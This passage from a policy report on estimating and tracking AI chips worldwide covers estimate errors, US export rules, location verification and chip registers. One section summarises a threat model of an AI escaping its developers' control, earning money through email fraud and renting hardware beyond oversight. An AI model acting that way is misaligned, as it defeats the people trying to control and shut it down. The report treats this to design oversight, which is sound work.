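Some apparent confirmations repeat the same estimate. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, says that the United States has 75% of the world's frontier computing power and China 15%, and credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve based its chart of computing capacity on Epoch AI's list of clusters, so all three publications rely on one source for these shares. MUFG also describes the shares as estimates for 2025–26 and as what the United States "controls", although the list records where clusters were in March 2025.

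The same can happen with smuggling estimates. Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 is probably a rounded version of Epoch AI's 466,000. In December 2026 Nanos and colleagues repeated SemiAnalysis's earlier claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips had reached China. The newer article adds details about the evidence, but the power figure is still a single firm's estimate.

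Epoch AI's own datasets also depend on one another, because its figures for owners, parts and electricity all start from its sales totals. Epoch AI warns that errors in the sales data carry over into the figures for parts. The datasets could therefore agree and still be wrong. An error in Nvidia's total would hardly change each company's share of it, which is one reason to trust shares more than absolute numbers.

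The hyperscalers' shares agree with Nvidia's public remarks for a similar reason. Epoch AI chose its 2025 shares to match everything Nvidia had said about large cloud providers and hyperscalers. Nvidia's more detailed accounts, published later, were a real test, and they suggest that Epoch AI's share for Meta is too high, unless Nvidia had changed its categories.

Even the two lower Chinese figures are not fully independent. Huawei's chips make up about two-thirds of the computing power attributed to China in the ownership data, and the customs estimate also has to include domestic production. If both use the same overestimate of Huawei's output, both shares will be too high.

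### How large the errors usually are

The final table gives uncertainty as a factor. A factor of 1.5 around an estimate of 300,000 chips means a range from 200,000 to 450,000. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each range should contain the true number about 90% of the time.

Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that its estimate for a single site is within a factor of 1.5 of the true number. For a 90% chance, the factor is about 1.7, which Epoch AI used to get its range for the Madison data centre. The published intervals for hyperscalers are narrower, but the TPU revision and the doubts about Meta suggest it would be safer to widen them to a factor of 1.3.

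No one has published error bars for a typical mid-sized country. If, for example, Malaysia imported $10 billion of AI servers in 2024 and 2025, subtracting its exports to China would leave $9.4 billion according to Malaysia's records, or $6.2 billion according to China's. The first figure is about 50% higher than the second. Estimating which chips the servers contained adds further error, because mistaking one Nvidia generation for another can nearly double the result. An error bar of a factor of 2 therefore seems reasonable for most countries, and a factor of 3 for a transit hub such as Malaysia.

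The "Other" category, which includes small hosts, could plausibly total from 1.8 million to 4 million H100e, depending on smuggling and the hyperscalers' share. Under the illustrative power laws, small hosts hold between 29% and 83% of it. Together, these ranges put the small hosts' total between 0.5 million and 3.3 million H100e, or within a factor of about 2.5 of 1.3 million. The real uncertainty is larger because nobody has measured how the sizes of small hosts are distributed.

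| Quantity | Typical uncertainty, as a factor | Basis | Published interval or judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total | 1.25 | About 17–25 million H100e around 20 million | Judgment, calculated partly from published intervals |
| A hyperscaler | 1.2–1.25 | Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Google and Meta | Published interval |
| A single large site | 1.5 | Epoch AI's 80% interval, or about 1.7 for 90% | Published interval |
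| US share of the world total | 1.1 | Customs records, the list of clusters and their known gaps | Judgment |
| China's stock | 1.5 | About 1.5–3 million H100e around 2 million | Judgment, calculated from published intervals |
| A mid-sized country | 2, or 3 for a transit hub | Gaps in trade records and unknown chip types | Judgment |
| All small hosts together | 3 or more | What remains after the large owners, and assumed host sizes | Judgment |

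## How exact must the count be, and what would improve it?

How accurate the count must be, and what data would make it accurate enough, depend on what the count is for. By mid-2026 the world total was uncertain by at least 6 million H100e in either direction. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing the United States with China, but it is hundreds of times the computing power an escaped AI might be able to rent.

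### Comparing countries for export controls

Officials who decide what companies may sell to China mostly need totals for a few countries, and current estimates are accurate enough for many of their decisions. China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 million to 3 million. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in storage in Hong Kong would increase that total by about 30%, or by 20% to 40% across the range. That is a large increase in every case, so an official deciding whether to allow such a shipment would gain little from a better count.

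The same estimates can't show whether enforcement is working. Epoch AI's central estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2025 is 480,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 189,000 to 1.3 million. If a new rule halved smuggling to 240,000 H100e the next year, that total would still fall within the 2025 interval. To open a case, investigators also need the serial numbers and last known addresses of particular chips, which national totals don't include.

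### Finding every cluster above a threshold

An international agreement to limit AI would need a list of clusters more than a total count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. Governments that signed it would have to find every cluster with more than 16 H100e and put it under monitoring. Three servers with eight H100s each would exceed the threshold, and so would a single rack of 72 GB200 chips, at about 182 H100e.

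The threshold looks less extreme next to another part of the draft, which bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to do that many, and a cluster of 1,000, the minimum for Epoch AI's list, would need about a month. The existing lists therefore start far too high for this purpose. If host sizes followed the illustrative power laws used earlier for small hosts, there would be 27 to 143 hosts with more than 16 chips for every host with more than 1,000.

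High coverage would not be enough either. A list covering 98% of the world's computing power in mid-2026 would miss about 620,000 H100e. The missing chips could be in one secret data centre with more than seven times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, or in almost 39,000 clusters at the threshold. The secret data centre would be a much more serious breach, but coverage would be 98% in both cases.

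### Computing power for a rogue AI

If an AI escaped its developers' control, governments could ask cloud companies to stop running it. The AI would then depend on hosts that refused to cooperate or that nobody knew to contact. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this danger in a scenario where AI agents earn money, pay for hardware and run more copies of themselves, until they can do as much work as thousands or possibly millions of people. METR estimated that agents capturing 5% of the takings from one kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

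At an assumed price of $2 an hour per H100, that income of $200 million would rent about 11,400 H100s for a year, or 0.04% of the world's computing power in mid-2026. Epoch AI rounds its total for the end of 2025 to 20 million H100e. If the unrounded figure were 20.1 million, rounding would leave out 100,000 H100e, almost nine times as much computing power as the rogue AI could rent.

Suppose the owners of 99% of the world's AI computing power cooperated with the people trying to stop the AI. The other 1% would be about 310,000 H100e, 27 times what $200 million could rent. Most of those chips would be busy with other work, but the AI would need fewer than one in 27 of them. The people trying to stop it would need to know which hosts held that 1% and how to reach them, and even an exact world total would hardly help with that. Many of the hosts would be small, and the combined holdings of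 small hosts are uncertain by a factor of three or more.

### What exporters now have to report

A rule the United States introduced on 19 November 2026 should give its officials better data on some of the countries where estimates are weakest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires sellers to have a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau, which runs American export controls, considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

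A sale needs no licence if the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. But whoever exports the chips, re-exports them from another country or transfers them within one must report the sale, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Morrison Foerster. A supplier should therefore have to report new chips sent to a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia, but apply for a licence to send them to a Malaysian company.

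Together these records could cover most new legal shipments to the five countries. For a transit hub such as Malaysia, they could replace an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of about 3, especially if they gave the number and model of the chips and the data centre's address. But they begin in November 2026, so they leave out chips that arrived earlier and have not changed hands.

The rule also covers computing power that companies rent over the internet. The Bureau had held since 2009 that its export rules did not apply to providing cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent its chips to a Chinese company without creating any American record of it.

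A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Data centres that were already providing that much to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

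The rule's limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, or 300 GB200s. Linked data centres that share work count as one. ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani in Malaysia, at about 91,000 H100e, would be 120 times the limit.

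Licence applications could therefore show much of what Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk could only estimate at between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100e. They will not show all of it, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses posts for a social media feed.

Few small hosts will appear in these applications, since most have far fewer than 760 H100s. That limit does not apply to shipments to the five countries, so records for those countries could include a university that buys one server. Small hosts in the United States and most of Europe will remain uncounted.

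The public will probably not see any of these records. American law keeps export licence applications and compulsory reports confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Totals sometimes become public, as happened with the approvals for more than 879,000 chips bound for China. The rule could still change, because the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

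### Checking a chip's location by its reply time

A report or licence gives a chip's intended destination. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. Location verification is meant to provide that information.

In the most promising version, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back an answer signed with its own secret key. The signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to go both ways, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

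greatest possible distance = reply time in milliseconds × 100 km

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away and cannot be in China. If the response takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of China, or it could be nearby on a slow network. A fast response is therefore good evidence that the chip is where it should be. Because a slow response has more than one possible explanation, it is only a reason to try a closer server or ask questions.

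*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. IAPS considers it precise enough for export controls, which usually require knowing only which country a chip is in.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, compared the method with several others in their 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only reply-time checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. GPS, video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

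The team then simulated what the two successful methods would cost and how many diverted chips they would find. In more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than reply-time checks did. To the extent that the scenarios are realistic, this is strong evidence about enforcement but weaker evidence about counting, because a method can find many smuggled chips per dollar and still leave a country's total uncertain.

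CSET put the number of trusted servers for a worldwide network at between 39 and 500, according to the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), which criticizes the idea. With only 39 servers, most countries would have none, and many chips would be too far from a server for their location to be narrowed to a small area.

The way chips sign their answers determines whether the system can include those already sold. Building the signing function into new hardware would be the most secure, but it would leave out every existing chip. Ordinary software would be the cheapest and least secure. CSET recommended changing the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, because companies can update it on chips that customers already have. IAPS was more optimistic about ordinary software and thought a version of it would be feasible and fairly cheap in the near future.

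CSET's firmware approach would not work on every older chip, though. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that can prove the chip's identity, and some export-controlled chips don't have one. Nvidia markets the H100 as its first GPU with this feature, so the approach probably wouldn't work on the 1.5–3 million older A100s. This matters most for small hosts, because A100s are still common in university research and among GPU clouds.

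With newer chips, a small host would be almost as easy to check as Microsoft, because each chip would respond to the check itself. Deciding what to do about chips that don't respond is harder. Suppose there are 1 million chips abroad and smugglers have diverted 2,000 of them, none of which respond. If 1% of the others also fail to respond because of faults or maintenance, officials will have almost 12,000 chips to investigate, and only one in six will have been smuggled. If smugglers had diverted 20,000 chips, two-thirds of those that didn't respond would be smuggled.

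### The Chip Security Act

American companies do not yet have to carry out such checks. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of them (Center for Strategic and International Studies, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The act is one of three chip-security bills that could become part of the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, with a final text due in December.

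Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the committee's version. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The Secretary would choose the mechanism, and both reply-time checks and periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify. The act would also require a report to the Bureau whenever the mechanism, after a reasonable time for repairs, still could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited destinations.

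The original bill allowed 180 days for both steps. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the Secretary would have two years to assess them and another two to require them. A year looks realistic for simpler measures, since Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could put in place in about that time.

Even if the act worked perfectly, it would leave out the roughly 22 million H100e in the United States, including all those at small American hosts, because it applies only to chips that companies send abroad or transfer there. A rogue AI could use the American chips as easily as any others. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the House version, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. If that bill applied inside the United States, it could fill much of this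 gap.

### Objections to location checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account. But in December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and it has confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in. That makes it hard to argue that finding the country is technically infeasible, although a tool for willing customers is easier to build than one that has to withstand smugglers.

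Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that nobody could track chips in real time on such a scale, and that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The committee's text doesn't require continuous tracking, so occasional checks would be enough. The objection about users is correct. In the dispute over Megaspeed, location checks could have shown whether the 50,000 missing chips were in Malaysia, but not which companies were renting them. Information about users has to come from the data centres, as it does under the November rule.

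The R Street Institute's main concern is security. It argues that adding a network connection to the trusted execution environment would weaken the part of the chip that protects customers' data and make the trusted servers targets too. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the method protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. That reply is only an assertion, but R Street's objection may also be overstated. These environments already produce signed proofs of a chip's identity that customers can check remotely, so the extra risk depends on how well companies write the new firmware. Independent security tests would be the best way to settle this before any law makes the feature compulsory.

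Supporters of location checks also argue that trade would suffer more without them. The Center for AI Safety says the Bureau would then have to either restrict exports broadly or accept large-scale smuggling. Events since the November rule give this argument some support. Nvidia reportedly halted AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). If customs data show a fall in those countries' imports in late 2026, that would therefore not necessarily mean that less was being sent on to China.

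Even with location checks, the Bureau might be unable to follow up most of the silent chips in the example above. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

### A register of serial numbers

A register would record each chip's serial number, owner and address, and owners would update it when they resold, moved or scrapped a chip. Analysts could then count chips directly instead of dividing revenue by an estimated price. The total would exclude scrapped chips and would count a GPU only once, even if three companies advertised it.

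The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could also help to verify a future treaty. IAPS recommends combining a central register with reply-time checks. The register would make the checks much more informative, because officials could compare each reply time with a declared address.

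A register could include small hosts, but it would probably be least accurate for them. A chip may be sold four times, from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally the user. If the parties reported 98% of sales at each step, the register would trace about 92% of such chips to their users. If a large company bought directly from the server maker, its chips would be sold only twice, and the figure would be 96%. Chips already in use would be even harder to trace, because Nvidia's records may end with the company that built the server.

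A register could improve public estimates even if it stayed confidential. If the Commerce Department published the number of chips in each country, rounded to the nearest 10,000, researchers could check their figures without learning where any company kept its machines. Even a yearly count of the serial numbers issued for each model would remove most of the uncertainty in the world total that comes from prices.

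### Inspections

An inspector can find out whether the servers are switched on and which generation of chip is inside, which can't be learned from a serial number or a satellite image. The Bureau already does some checks at foreign customers' premises. Inspections cost too much per chip to replace the other measures, but they can show how reliable those measures are.

To improve the count, inspectors should choose sites at random. Rehman points out that the Chip Security Act provides only for "periodic" audits, and argues for random or short-notice visits like those that nuclear inspectors make. Random selection would also let inspectors estimate how often hosts throughout a register have fewer chips than they declared. If they visited 400 randomly chosen hosts and found shortfalls at 40, the estimated share among all registered hosts would be about 10%, with a 90% interval from 7.5% to 12.5%.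 Today's estimates of chip numbers have no error rate measured from a random sample.

Hosts that never registered can't be in that sample. Inspectors could estimate how many there are by sampling buildings instead. SemiAnalysis already tracks more than 6,000 data centres worldwide, and governments could visit a few hundred chosen at random, count the accelerators in every rented room and scale up the result. Such a survey could include the hypothetical Polish university's four servers in Warsaw.

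The result would be rough, because one building can hold thousands of times as many chips as another, and the survey would miss machines in laboratories, offices and garages. But it would provide the first real data on how many small hosts there are for each large one.
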